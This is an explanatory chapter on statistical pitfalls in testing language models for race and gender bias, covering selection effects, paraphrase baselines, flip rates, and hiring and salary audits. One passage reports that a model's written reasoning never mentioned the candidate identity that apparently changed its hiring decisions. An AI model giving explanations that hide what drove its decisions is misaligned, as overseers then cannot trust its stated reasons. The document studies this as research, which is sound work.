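In these examples, we know the true effect because we invented it. With real models, testers can see how much selection matters by using some of the runs to choose cases and other runs to measure the effect in those cases. Zhang and Long (2026) did this in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* with SkillsBench, a benchmark of coding agents. Like a counterfactual test, SkillsBench compares a model's results under two conditions, though it does not test for social bias. The agents attempt each task with and without "skills", folders of instructions and scripts meant to help them.

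Skills raised the average score by 18.7 percentage points but seemed to do harm in 169 of 1,421 cells, where a cell is one agent set-up on one task. Each cell had at most three runs per condition. Zhang and Long took the 1,202 cells with at least two runs in each condition, set aside one random run per condition, and used the remaining runs to choose cells. They then looked at the chosen cells' results on the held-out runs, averaging over 2,000 random splits.

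| How they chose the cells | Average effect on the runs used to choose | Average effect on the held-out runs | 95% interval for the held-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills seemed to lower the score | −56.2 points | −9.9 points | −16.8 to −2.7 |
| Score without skills was at least 80% | −16.1 points | −0.5 points | −4.0 to +3.1 |

The apparent losses shrank by more than four-fifths. The average effect over all cells was +18.7, so the chosen cells moved about 60% of the way from −56.2 back to that average. Since they did not move all the way, the losses were not pure noise on average. Zhang and Long warn against treating the ratio of the two figures as the share of real harm. The chosen cells probably have a mixture of effects, and a temporary fault could have affected several runs in the same condition.

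Results for whole tasks were unstable too. On a task about clustering images of clouds on Mars, skills raised the average score by 38.1 points in one of the two batches of data and lowered it by 28.2 points in the other. Of the 13 tasks that had an overall loss and appeared in both batches, eight showed a gain in one batch and a loss in the other.

The row for high baselines is perhaps more instructive for bias testers, because the researchers chose those cells by the score without skills rather than by the size of the effect. But the effect is the score with skills minus the score without, so a lucky result in the runs without skills makes a cell more likely to qualify and also makes its effect more negative.

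The same thing can happen in a hiring test. Suppose a model accepts every application 70% of the time, regardless of the name, and a tester runs each one three times with a man's name and three times with a woman's. The tester then looks only at "strong male applicants", those accepted all three times with the man's name. About 34% of the applications qualify (0.7³). Their success rate is 100% with the man's name and about 70% with the woman's, so switching to a woman's name appears to lower a strong applicant's success rate by about 30 percentage points. If the tester instead picks the applications accepted all three times with the woman's name, switching to a man's name appears to lower the rate by the same amount.

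Zhang and Long also tested acting on such differences. Choosing whichever condition had scored better in each cell seemed to beat always using skills by 5.2 points. When they shuffled the labels of the two conditions, so that skills could have no effect, the same rule seemed to gain 9.7 points. On held-out runs, the rule lost 1.6 points. A company that tried two prompts for each occupation and kept the one with the smaller measured gap could likewise mistake chance differences for a reduction in bias.

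### When data can serve twice

Statisticians call this circular analysis, or double dipping. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, describe it as using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. In one of their examples, researchers measure a set of neurons before and after a treatment and find no overall change in activity. They then group the neurons by their initial activity and find that the less active ones became more active and the more active ones became less active, a pattern that noise alone could produce.

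Their general rule is that selection is fine if the result would be statistically independent of the selection criterion when there is no real effect. A tester can therefore choose film reviews that mention directors, or CVs from a particular school district, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the measured gaps. Such selection doesn't distort the results, though they may not apply to other reviews or CVs.

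It is not always obvious whether a selection criterion is independent of the measured effect. *Neural representations of situations and mental states* describes a study that selected the parts of brain scans that gave reliable readings, and then tested how those readings related to a separate set of ratings. The ratings had no role in the selection, so the researchers could use the same scans for both steps. A bias tester might similarly keep only the texts on which a language model gives stable answers. The tester could then easily underestimate the bias, even though the criterion ignores the gap, because answers are most stable when the model is nearly certain, and those are the texts where gaps in probability are smallest.

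Some critics think the warnings about double dipping have gone too far. In *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) reject the blanket rule that researchers may use data only once. A test's validity depends instead on whether its calculation reflects how the researchers used the data. The ordinary t-test calculates both the average and the standard deviation from the same sample, and it is valid because its formula accounts for this. They also argue that looking at data beforehand often does no harm, for example when researchers then run the test they had already planned.

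One of their examples applies directly to bias testing. Researchers see which of two averages is larger, then run a one-sided test in that direction. When there is no difference, the usual 5% cutoff of 1.645 standard errors gives a false alarm 10% of the time. Raising the cutoff to 1.96 brings this back to 5%. So a tester who notices that "she" lowers the scores, and then decides to test for bias against women, can still run a valid test on the same sentences by using the higher cutoff.

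Devezer and colleagues seem right about this, and their argument also covers the search through 50 term pairs. If the tester allows for having picked the largest of 50 independent estimates, the cutoff rises from 1.96 to about 3.28 standard errors, or from 0.039 to 0.066. The largest estimate is typically 0.05, which would then no longer count as evidence of bias. The higher cutoff reduces false alarms, but if a pair exceeds 0.066, its estimated gap is still likely to be too large.

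In principle, the tester can also correct for the 2021 filter. If the neighbours of zero-gap seeds average 0.02 and the correlation is 0.5, dividing 0.02 by 1 − 0.5 gives the model's average bias of 0.04. However, the tester cannot estimate that correlation from seeds that all have nearly the same gap. Estimating it requires the unfiltered seeds, and their average gap is already an estimate of the bias.

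## Is the model reacting to identity or to any change of wording?

A tester can choose sentences without looking at their gaps, estimate the average gap precisely, and still be wrong about its cause. Changing "he" to "she" changes both the person's gender and the wording, and language models sometimes change their answers after edits that preserve the meaning. If a gender swap changes a model's answers on 15% of medical questions, that is much weaker evidence of a strong reaction to gender when a trivial rewording also changes its answers on 14% of them.

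Yang, Levy and colleagues report almost exactly these figures in *Compared to What?*. They argue that testers should compare each swap's effect with that of a harmless edit of the same size.

### One edit, two changes

The argument comes from research on cause and effect, especially in epidemiology. The question "How does losing weight affect life expectancy?" has no single answer, because people can lose weight through diet, surgery or illness, which affect their health differently. The question is well defined only if the way people lose weight makes no difference to their life expectancy, a condition epidemiologists call treatment variation irrelevance.

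A tester can also change a patient's gender in several ways, by editing the pronouns, the first name or a line that reads "patient gender: male". Each edit introduces words with their own frequency and associations, and the model may react to those rather than to the gender.

Yang and colleagues list three remedies from the epidemiological literature. A tester can make the edit so specific that only one version exists, try many versions and check that the effect is stable, or find conditions under which an average over versions is still meaningful. Yang and colleagues use a form of the third, testing whether the identity swap changes the model's output more than a harmless edit would.

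Tamkin and colleagues rewrote their decision questions in several styles and signalled race and gender both by name and by explicit label. Claude 2.0 favoured women and people who were not white much less when the questions used names. The effect was still statistically significant for every group except Black people, whom the model had favoured very consistently when the questions used explicit labels. Some of the model's reaction to "Black" may therefore have been to the label rather than to race.

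### A paraphrase of the same size

To build the paraphrase baseline, Yang and colleagues measure the share of the text's tokens that the swap changes. They then ask GPT-5.2 to reword the original, keeping its meaning and changing about the same share of tokens. It gets up to 50 attempts, with feedback on how much it changed, to come within 0.5 percentage points of the target. If every attempt misses, they normally keep the closest one that changes less than the swap.

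Llama 3.1 8B changed its answers more often when more of the text was reworded. As the share of reworded tokens rose from 5% to 60%, its flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on whether patients could look after themselves at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether they should see a doctor. Almost any gender swap would therefore look harmless if it were compared with a heavy paraphrase.

One of their texts is a Reddit post from a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes ache when she sneezes. It has 58 tokens, and the only sign of gender is "28F", so the swap changes one token, or 1.7%. The matched paraphrase also changes one, turning "a somewhat intense ache" into "a fairly intense ache". Here is how the tests would treat this text, with invented probabilities that the model says she should see a doctor:

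| Version | Probability of "yes" | Log-odds | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.41 | |
| Gender swapped to male | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.0079 |
| Paraphrased | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.0047 |

The last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answer probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a yes/no answer with probability p,

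H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The divergence is the entropy of the average probability minus the average of the two entropies. For the gender swap, that is H(0.65) − [H(0.60) + H(0.70)]/2, or 0.934 − 0.926, which is about 0.008.

For each text, the paired test subtracts the paraphrase's divergence from the swap's, which here leaves about +0.003. It then checks whether the average difference across all texts is significantly above zero. Because the test compares two edits of the same text, it doesn't matter much that some texts are more sensitive to editing than others.

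A divergence has no direction, so Yang and colleagues also use a signed regression. They code a swap to female as d = +1 and a swap to male as d = −1, and fit

Δ = βd + error,

where Δ is the log-odds after the swap minus the log-odds after the paraphrase. Since d is always +1 or −1, the best estimate of β is simply the average of d × Δ. The sneezing patient contributes −(0.85 − 0.08), or −0.77, which means that the model recommends a doctor less readily for the woman. If the comparison were with the original text instead, the contribution would be −0.44.

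The paraphrase accounts for the other 0.33, which tends to cancel out over many texts, especially if the set has equal numbers of men and women. The regression then gives practically the signed mean gap in log-odds, where the direction of the swap sets each sign. The paraphrase therefore has very little effect on the regression, although it matters a great deal in the paired test.

### Gender swaps in medical questions

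MedQA is a collection of questions in the style of medical licensing exams. Yang and colleagues removed the questions where gender was clinically relevant, which left 919, and tested two reasoning models from DeepSeek's R1 family. The 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer on 14.9% of questions after a gender swap and on 14.1% after a matched paraphrase (p = 0.27). For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a significant difference (p = 0.04). The paired test on divergences also found a significant difference only for the larger model.

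The smaller model could easily react to gender as much as the larger one, so these results don't show that only the larger model reacts to it. The larger model's excess over the paraphrase was 1.4 percentage points and the smaller model's was 0.8, but the margin of error on the smaller model's excess, estimated from the p-value, is roughly 2.6 points either way. The paraphrases do show that a flip rate of 14.9% greatly overstates how much the model reacts to gender in particular.

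Yang and colleagues then re-examined a finding from *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which had altered patients' texts by swapping or removing gender terms, adding hedges such as "maybe", or adding "colorful" language such as "wow" and "really". Four language models and 36 medical students answered three yes/no questions about whether each patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed tests or other resources. Answers to the original texts predicted answers to the altered ones less well for the models than for the students. Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that models are more sensitive than clinicians to gender and style, but they had no paraphrases to compare with.

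The study's measure of consistency, mutual information, also depends on how evenly the answers are split. A model that answers yes in 99% of cases can score at most 0.08 bits even if its answers never change, while someone who answers yes half the time can reach 1 bit. The models almost never advised managing at home and almost always recommended tests or other resources, so part of their low scores probably came from this imbalance rather than from inconsistency.

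The new analysis used 100 of the texts and two Llama 3.1 models. Combining four kinds of edit, three questions, two models and five measures gave 120 tests, each comparing an edit with its matched paraphrase. Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing, all for colorful language on the 8B model and none for gender. Those five results need some caution, because colorful language changed so many tokens that the paraphrases often fell short of the target amount of change. The match was much better for gender, with 98% of paraphrases within the tolerance.

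Yang and colleagues also sampled each prompt ten times to see how often the answer changed when the wording stayed the same. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repetition could explain, including the gender swap on two of the three questions for the 70B model. Only two of the 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not account for the whole drop from 14 to two. Even so, a tester who only reruns prompts could easily mistake sensitivity to wording for sensitivity to gender.

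The positive control was the question "Is this patient male?", asked before and after a gender swap. The 8B model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the 70B model in 96%, and every measure detected the difference. The negative control was the same question, asked after making the patient a year older. For the 8B model, four of the five measures detected no effect beyond that of paraphrasing, and the fifth was borderline (p = 0.046). The positive control shows only that the test can detect a very large effect, and a bias that changes 3% of answers is much harder to detect.

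### Small shifts in one direction

The signed regression showed a clear bias in another dataset, Bias in Bios, which contains short professional biographies. Yang and colleagues had two Qwen3 models choose the person's profession in 4,472 of these biographies, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.52 for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 32B model. The flip rates for gender swaps were only 0.6 and 0.7 percentage points higher than those for paraphrases.

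A half-unit drop in log-odds would lower a biography's chance of "professor" from 50% to 38%, but hardly any biographies were that close to the threshold, since their log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the 8B model's excess flip rate was no longer significant (p = 0.09), but the regression estimate was still −0.55.

DiscrimEval, the 70 yes/no decisions that Tamkin and colleagues wrote for Claude 2.0, seemed to give the opposite result. Yang and colleagues ran the decisions on the two Llama 3.1 models and compared 14 demographic profiles with a 60-year-old white man. On the 70B model, changing "white" to "Black" raised the log-odds of a favourable decision by 1.00 on average, twice the shift in the biographies. But after correction for multiple testing, none of the 14 comparisons showed a significantly larger effect than the matched paraphrases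 on either model.

The number of texts explains part of the contrast, since 70 decisions provide far less evidence than 4,472 biographies. The choice of test probably matters more. For DiscrimEval, Yang and colleagues used only unsigned measures, because the signed regression fits less naturally when every profile is compared with a single reference. Unsigned measures test whether the swap moves the answers further than a paraphrase does, but not whether it consistently moves them in the same direction.

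Suppose changing "he" to "she" always lowers the log-odds of a loan by 0.2, while paraphrasing raises them by 0.2 half the time and lowers them by 0.2 the other half. The unsigned test, which compares only the sizes of the shifts, will find no difference, however many applications the tester uses. But over 100 applications, the average shift is −0.2 for the swap and probably within 0.04 of zero for the paraphrases. Both edits will flip some borderline decisions, but the swap will flip them only against women, while the paraphrases will flip about as many in applicants' favor as against them.

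An average shift of +1.00 over 70 decisions is hard to explain by paraphrase noise of this kind. Even if each paraphrase typically moved the log-odds by 2 units in a random direction, the average over 70 decisions would typically be only about 0.24 from zero. The published result shows that these models are about as sensitive to small rewordings as to a person's race, but is weak evidence that they treat racial groups alike, since a signed comparison might well have detected a preference.

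Random sampling makes flip rates even less useful for finding a consistent direction. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, gave a clinical agent identical cases ten times each, and its actions differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs. Across six models, this rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. They also worked out how an effect changes the flip rate. If the probability of an action is p for one group and q for the other, the expected flip rate between single runs is

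p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)².

The term in square brackets is the sum of the rates at which the model disagrees with itself when rerun on each version, so half of it is the average background rate. The effect of identity adds only its square to that rate.

For example, suppose a model prescribes a strong painkiller to men 50% of the time and to women 60% of the time. The expected flip rate between a man's case and a woman's is 50%, the same as between two runs of the man's case. This comparison shows no reaction to gender, even though women get the drug 10 percentage points more often. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend a signed paired test, which checks whether the changes mostly favour one group.

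### What a null result can rule out

With 100 texts, the comparison with paraphrases can miss quite large effects. Suppose a gender swap changes the answer on 10% of texts and a matched paraphrase changes it on 5%, independently. The 5-point difference has a standard error of about 3.7 points, and the MedPerturb analysis required a result more than 2.6 standard errors above zero, so a test of flip rates would detect this doubling only about one time in ten. Tests based on divergence had far more power in simulations by Yang and colleagues, so finding no gender effect on those measures is better evidence that there is none than finding no effect in the flip rates.

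The paraphrases may also make the test too strict. "Somewhat intense" and "fairly intense" mean nearly the same thing, but the intensity of an ache is relevant to whether someone should see a doctor, and in this case the patient's gender probably isn't. Two edits can change the same number of tokens without being equally important. Yang and colleagues accept that a rewording can shift the emphasis of a medical text or make the patient sound less reliable. When that happens, the model may have good reason to change its answer, and the effect of the identity swap has to exceed a real medical effect as well as random sensitivity to wording.

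Inserting a neutral word in the same position helps show whether a model is reacting to identity or to any change of wording. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) compares the effects of inserting "White", "Black" and "standing" at the same point in otherwise identical texts. Averaged over five models, "White" raised F1, a common accuracy score, by 0.025 and "Black" raised it by 0.102, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008. The reaction to "Black" therefore doesn't seem to come just from inserting an extra word. But "standing" is only one neutral word, and another might have had a larger effect.

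A tester can show that a difference is small by using equivalence testing, which means setting a margin and checking that the whole confidence interval lies inside it. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) did this after they had corrected for the number of tests and found no significant differences in 1,386 comparisons between patients of different races and sexes.

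On 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 differences in rated pain were equivalent to zero within 0.25 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Only 170 of 238 differences in how often the models offered an opioid were equivalent to zero within 5 percentage points, and including all 238 required a margin of 16.3 points. The study is strong evidence that these models rated pain almost equally, but it does not rule out differences in treatment that would matter to patients.

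### A change in one answer out of five

Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six models 150 MedQA questions, first unchanged and then with each of six opening phrases, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". Across 5,400 comparisons, the answer changed 1,097 times (20.3%). They present this as evidence of demographic bias and instability, but the study lacks a suitable baseline.

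Their baseline was the same question without the added phrase, answered at a temperature of 0.7, at which repeated answers can differ. They ran each question ten times but don't report how often the answers changed between runs, and they report no comparison with a paraphrase or a neutral phrase. In the two studies above, an 8B model changed 14.1% of its MedQA answers after a paraphrase, and a clinical model could change up to 23.7% of its decisions with no edit at all. Those studies used different models and tasks, so their figures can't simply be subtracted from 20.3%, but they show that ordinary instability could account for much of that 20.3%.

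The added phrase could also change the patient's age. If the question didn't open with an age in the expected form, the software used 45, even when that contradicted the case. One prompt began with a 45-year-old white male and then described a 25-year-old woman with double vision. On this question, MedGemma, a medical model from Google, changed its answer for four of the six phrases. Age affects whether multiple sclerosis or a tumour is more likely, so these changes may have had nothing to do with race or sex.

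The summary figures are also hard to interpret. The six models' answer-change rates range from 16.0% to 59.3% and average 36%, but the overall rate is 20.3%. These two figures should be equal because each model contributed 900 comparisons, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Purkayastha and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed age prevents them from isolating the effects of race or sex, and they describe the method as a stress test. They could run a better test on their existing data by comparing the "Black male" and "white male" versions of each question, since both have the same extra phrase and the same wrong age. They could check whether the answers differed more often than in repeated runs, and whether the differences consistently favoured one group.

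### What averaging over neighbours removes

The averaging in a neighbourhood test gives some protection against random reactions to wording. For one pair of terms, such as "he" and "she", write the gap in sentence x as

F(x) = b + w + u(x).

Here b is the model's average reaction to the group, and w is the average side effect of using these particular words, which was large in the "straight to video" problem. The term u(x) is the effect specific to each sentence, and it averages zero over the sentences of interest. With enough different seed sentences, u(x) largely cancels and the average approaches b + w, but adding more sentences cannot separate b from w.

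Some evidence suggests that reactions to irrelevant wording cancel out on average. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) reports a test of 26 models, with 30 answers to each statistics question before and after irrelevant context was added. Changes in accuracy centred near zero, with no consistent rise or fall.

The effects of rewording may not cancel out across cases, however. Yang and colleagues repeated an older test in which GPT-2 Large decided whether to refuse pain treatment to patients in 50 cases. They made 28 sets of paraphrases, and every set shifted the average probability of refusal significantly before correction for multiple testing. So did adding "This patient record has been reviewed." to the cases, for all eight combinations of race and gender. These shifts would mostly have cancelled out if they had been equally likely to go up or down in each case. A phrase or identity term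 that appears in every text can push all the results in the same direction.

First names can have the same effect. In one part of their study, Young and Matthews used two names for each group. Google's Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate the pain of all seven other groups slightly higher than that of white men, but almost all of the difference came from one of the two white men's names. The other patients' ratings were on average 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's.

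The two white men's average ratings, 7.67 and 7.77, differed by 0.10 points, about as much as the largest gap for any group (0.117 points, for Hispanic women). Swapping one name for another from the same group is therefore a useful baseline, because it changes the name without changing the race or gender it signals. Using many names per group also helps because their individual side effects can cancel out, though any side effect they all share would remain.

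Pronouns offer fewer alternatives, but a tester can still compare several pairs, such as "he/she", "man/woman" and "actor/actress". The tester can also measure the average gap for harmless pairs such as "film/movie", each in its own neighbourhood. If harmless pairs often produce average gaps of 0.03, a gap of 0.03 between "he" and "she" is weak evidence of gender bias, however many neighbours the tester uses.

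## What have wider perturbation tests found in current language models?

Testers can apply the neighbourhood idea to prompts by varying whole passages instead of single words. They keep the swap fixed, such as replacing a white-sounding name on a CV with a Black-sounding one, and change the employer, the instructions, the number of places, or whether the model has to reason before it answers. Such tests have found gaps between groups that are close to zero in one context and near 10 percentage points in another. The same model can also favour women in one task and men in another.

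People write most prompt contexts by hand, so a study may have only three or four instead of many thousands. With so few, reporting each context separately is more useful than averaging over them, but the results still depend heavily on how the researchers chose the contexts.

### Adding a company description

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview IT workers. Each run used between 111 and 120 real CVs. They changed the name, email address and pronouns on each CV to make four versions, for a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman.

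Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another, taken from Tamkin and colleagues' study, was a stern warning not to discriminate against disadvantaged groups or in their favour. The third was a request for the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the fourth was a long statement about equal opportunity.

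In the simple setting, the prompt contained little else. In the realistic setting, it said that Meta was hiring for mid-level IT jobs and added several hundred words about the company's culture from its careers page. The table gives averages over the four instructions. A positive gap means the model chose to interview Black candidates more often than white ones with the same CV.

| Model | Share interviewed, simple → Meta | Gap in points, simple → Meta | Gap in log-odds, simple → Meta |
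|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% → 80% | +0.5 → +2.1 | +0.10 → +0.13 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% → 54% | −0.7 → +10.3 | −0.05 → +0.42 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% → 83% | +0.5 → +3.8 | +0.07 → +0.28 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% → 40% | +1.9 → +11.6 | +0.17 → +0.49 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 84% → 68% | +1.1 → +8.9 | +0.08 → +0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% → 49% | +0.5 → +8.4 | +0.03 → +0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 75% → 59% | +1.1 → +6.6 | +0.06 → +0.27 |

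All seven models look almost neutral on race in the simple setting, but once the prompt describes Meta, all seven favour Black candidates under each of the four instructions. These 28 results are not independent, since the models received the same CVs, but chance is a poor explanation for their agreement.

The gender gaps were mostly smaller. With the Meta text, they ranged from 0.3 to 6.8 points in favour of women. GPT-4o already favoured women by 3.8 points in the simple setting.

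The size of the gap varied a lot between instructions. Mistral's gap was 4 points with the stern warning and 13 to 15 with the other three instructions. But Gemini's gap with the stern warning was 11 points, about twice as large as with the first or third instruction, so no wording was reliably the best. Because every prompt included one of the four instructions, the experiment also can't show what effect the Meta text would have without any instruction against bias.

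### Are the models more biased or only stricter?

The Meta text made every model more selective. That probably left more candidates near the threshold, where the same preference changes more answers.

The log-odds column roughly allows for this. It is calculated from the average interview rates for Black and white candidates, not from the model's probabilities for each CV. For Gemma-2 27B, the gap grew more than fourfold in percentage points but hardly at all in log-odds, so greater strictness could explain nearly the whole change. For Mistral, it grew sixfold in points and a little under threefold in log-odds. For the other five models, the log-odds gap grew too much for strictness to be the main explanation, although the starting values are unreliable because, with 222 CV versions per racial group, a gap of 0.5 points is a single application.

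Karvonen and Marks report that asking models to write one or two sentences of reasoning before answering yes or no removed the racial gap in the Meta context. The gap returned when they also told the models that the company could interview only 10 of more than 200 applicants and wanted roughly the top 10%.

This description fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose average gap fell from 8.4 points to almost exactly zero, then rose to about 7 with the selectivity rule. But GPT-4o's gap persisted, at 6.6 points without reasoning, 3.8 with reasoning, and 4.6 with reasoning and the selectivity rule. In log-odds, these gaps are 0.27, 0.24 and 0.29, so GPT-4o's preference may have stayed about the same while its interview rate rose from 59% to 80% and then fell to 20%.

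This comparison can't be made for Claude, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everybody under the selectivity rule and the researchers therefore used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the runs with written reasoning. The older model's gap was about 2.5 points without the rule and 8 with it.

A gap of a few percentage points can matter a great deal when a model accepts few people. Under one instruction, with the selectivity rule, GPT-4o chose 14 of the 222 white versions and 28 of the 222 Black versions for an interview. The gap was only 6.3 percentage points, but the model chose Black candidates twice as often.

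### How the contexts were chosen

Karvonen and Marks used three employers, Meta, General Motors and Palantir, but don't explain why they chose these three or say whether they tried others. They also don't report every combination. They report results for General Motors only with the selectivity rule and only for the four open models, where the average racial gaps were between 2.5 and 5.8 points. They report results for Palantir only for the three commercial models.

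If the researchers tried many contexts and kept those with large gaps, the 12-point maximum would overstate the gap a new employer should expect, an effect known as the winner's curse. Nothing in the paper shows that they did this, and they report results for all four instructions, including those with small gaps. Still, it is safest to conclude only that these contexts can produce gaps of this size, since a typical company description may not. The published error bars are also probably too narrow, because they treat results under the four instructions as independent even though the CVs are the same.

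The diversity language on the careers pages is an obvious possible cause of the gaps, and all three company texts contain some. When the researchers deleted the part of Meta's text about accessibility and engagement, which held most of its diversity language, the gaps stayed about as large. They did not repeat this test for the other two companies.

In the discussion under the post *Race and gender bias as an example of unfaithful chain of thought*, which presents the same results, one reader suggested that the models expect a screening program at these firms to favour minorities. This would be easy to test, since it would predict a different gap for a company with a different reputation. Another reader objected that the "realistic" prompts contain almost no information about the job. The reply acknowledged this and explained that most of the CVs would have been a bad match for any one detailed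 job description. The reply to a separate comment said that adding the top-10% rule often raised the gap from about 2% to 10%, but gave no firm explanation.

### Evidence from inside the models

The written reasoning did not reveal the preference. In 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision with the candidate's identity, none of the explanations mentioned race or gender. In one case, the model accepted a CV under the name "Tamika Williams", citing transferable skills and leadership, but rejected the same CV under the name "Todd Baker", partly for having mainly government and military experience. Each explanation is plausible on its own, and only the comparison shows that something else affected the decision.

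Karvonen and Marks also changed the open models' internal activity. They recorded it while the models read simple prompts about Black and white people, or men and women, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction u. While the model then read CVs, they moved its activity v along that direction to the midpoint b between the two groups:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

The edit brought the average racial gaps in the Meta context to 1 point or less. It also helps separate the effect of identity from that of wording. In another run, the researchers replaced names with membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured the Black colleges' alumni by 2 to 8 points. A college name signals prestige and region as well as race, but the edit, which the researchers had derived from unrelated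 prompts about race and gender, removed most of this gap too. This suggests that the models were not reacting only to the colleges' reputations.

However, the edit also raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate for candidates from 54% to 67% and cut its score on a general knowledge test by 3.7 points. Averaging across instructions can also hide gender gaps. The same model favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another, and these gaps nearly cancel when averaged.

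### Hiring audits agree on direction more than on size

In their 2024 audit of teaching applications, Gaebler and colleagues found differences in the same direction in eight earlier models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Sonnet, though the racial differences were smaller in the two Mistral models. They also varied the context, but only for GPT-3.5. The pattern remained when they reworded the prompts, told the model to follow US anti-discrimination guidelines, or removed the interview transcripts. It also remained when they replaced the diverse Texas school district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, so the model was probably not matching teachers to pupils by race.

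Gao and colleagues' 2026 audit covered 14 models, the newest from April 2026. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one that significantly favoured white names or men. Nine of the other 13 significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, although two of those nine results would not remain significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The other four (Llama-3.3-70B, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-oss-120b) showed no clear racial gap. Excluding GPT-3.5-turbo, 12 models had gender results, and ten of them favoured women, by up to 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

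Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest racial gap, again shows how much of a flip rate can be noise. The model gave different answers on 3,643 of 24,024 pairs, or 15%. Given the gap of 3.0 points, about 2,180 of these changes favoured the Black name and 1,460 the white one, so most of them cancelled out.

Gao and colleagues interpret their results as a reversal between model generations, probably caused by changes in the training that follows initial training on text. But their 2023 generation is a single model, and Gaebler and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction in a version of GPT-3.5. Gaebler and colleagues' model summarised full applications for teaching jobs and then rated them from 1 to 5, while Gao and colleagues' model gave a one-word answer about an entry-level job at a large firm. The model's age alone can't explain the difference, but the task, the form of the answer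 or the exact version of the model could.

Gemini 2.5 Flash appears in both the 2025 and 2026 audits, so their effect sizes can be compared more directly. It favoured Black candidates by 0.4 points in Gao and colleagues' test and by 0.5 in Karvonen and Marks' simple setting, but by 8.4 with the Meta text. The postings in the 2026 audit already named a real company, so naming one is probably not enough to produce the larger gap. That audit's prompts had no culture text and no instruction against bias, and its invented candidates may have included fewer borderline cases. Any of these differences could matter, but nobody has varied them one at a time on the same CVs.

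Two other studies found preferences in the opposite direction. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, kept the candidate's qualifications fixed and varied the job advertisement. They tested six open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, Mistral, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Words like "competitive" and "decisive" in the advertisement lowered the scores of female candidates, and words like "collaborative" partly reversed this. Phrases like "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-white candidates. On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is complete separation of the scores, the gender effect was 0.31 and the racial effects ranged from 0.65 to 0.76.

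These models were given an explicit label such as "Female" or "Asian American" instead of a name, and a further experiment by Kitahara and Yamaguchi identified the label as the main cause. The models also rated how well the job suited the person, which is more likely to elicit stereotypes than asking whether the person deserves an interview. The gender result may also be due to the job titles, which changed with the wording, from "Senior Sales Strategist" to "Patient Care Coordinator". The titles stayed the same in the race advertisements.

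The most lopsided result comes from Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, which describes tests of a different kind of system. The three models tested select CVs by retrieval, which means ranking them by how closely they match a job description. White-associated names came out ahead in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. These percentages measure how often each group came out ahead, not by how much, so they can't be compared with the gaps of 3 or 8 points in the other audits. Training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers may also do little to reduce bias in a retrieval system, because that system never answers questions about candidates.

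### Salary advice goes the other way

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked older models three separate questions about the same 120 CVs. The study grew out of a 2024 thesis and tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini, Mistral and three sizes of Llama 2. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man and usually rated women as better qualified, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women lower salaries. The average pay gap was small, under 3 cents on the dollar, but it favored men while the hiring gap favored women, so a hiring test can't stand in for a test of pay.

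Newer models show a pay gap in the same direction. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, collected 86,000 model responses to people preparing to negotiate a job offer. The first 6,000 were open-ended answers to users who stated their gender. In these, the models suggested salaries that were $2,408 higher for men on average, and higher for men in all six combinations of age and occupation.

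The other 80,000 responses came in equal numbers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This time only names and pronouns signalled gender, and all the names were typical of white Americans. Every model recommended higher salaries for men. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude and averaged $5,820.

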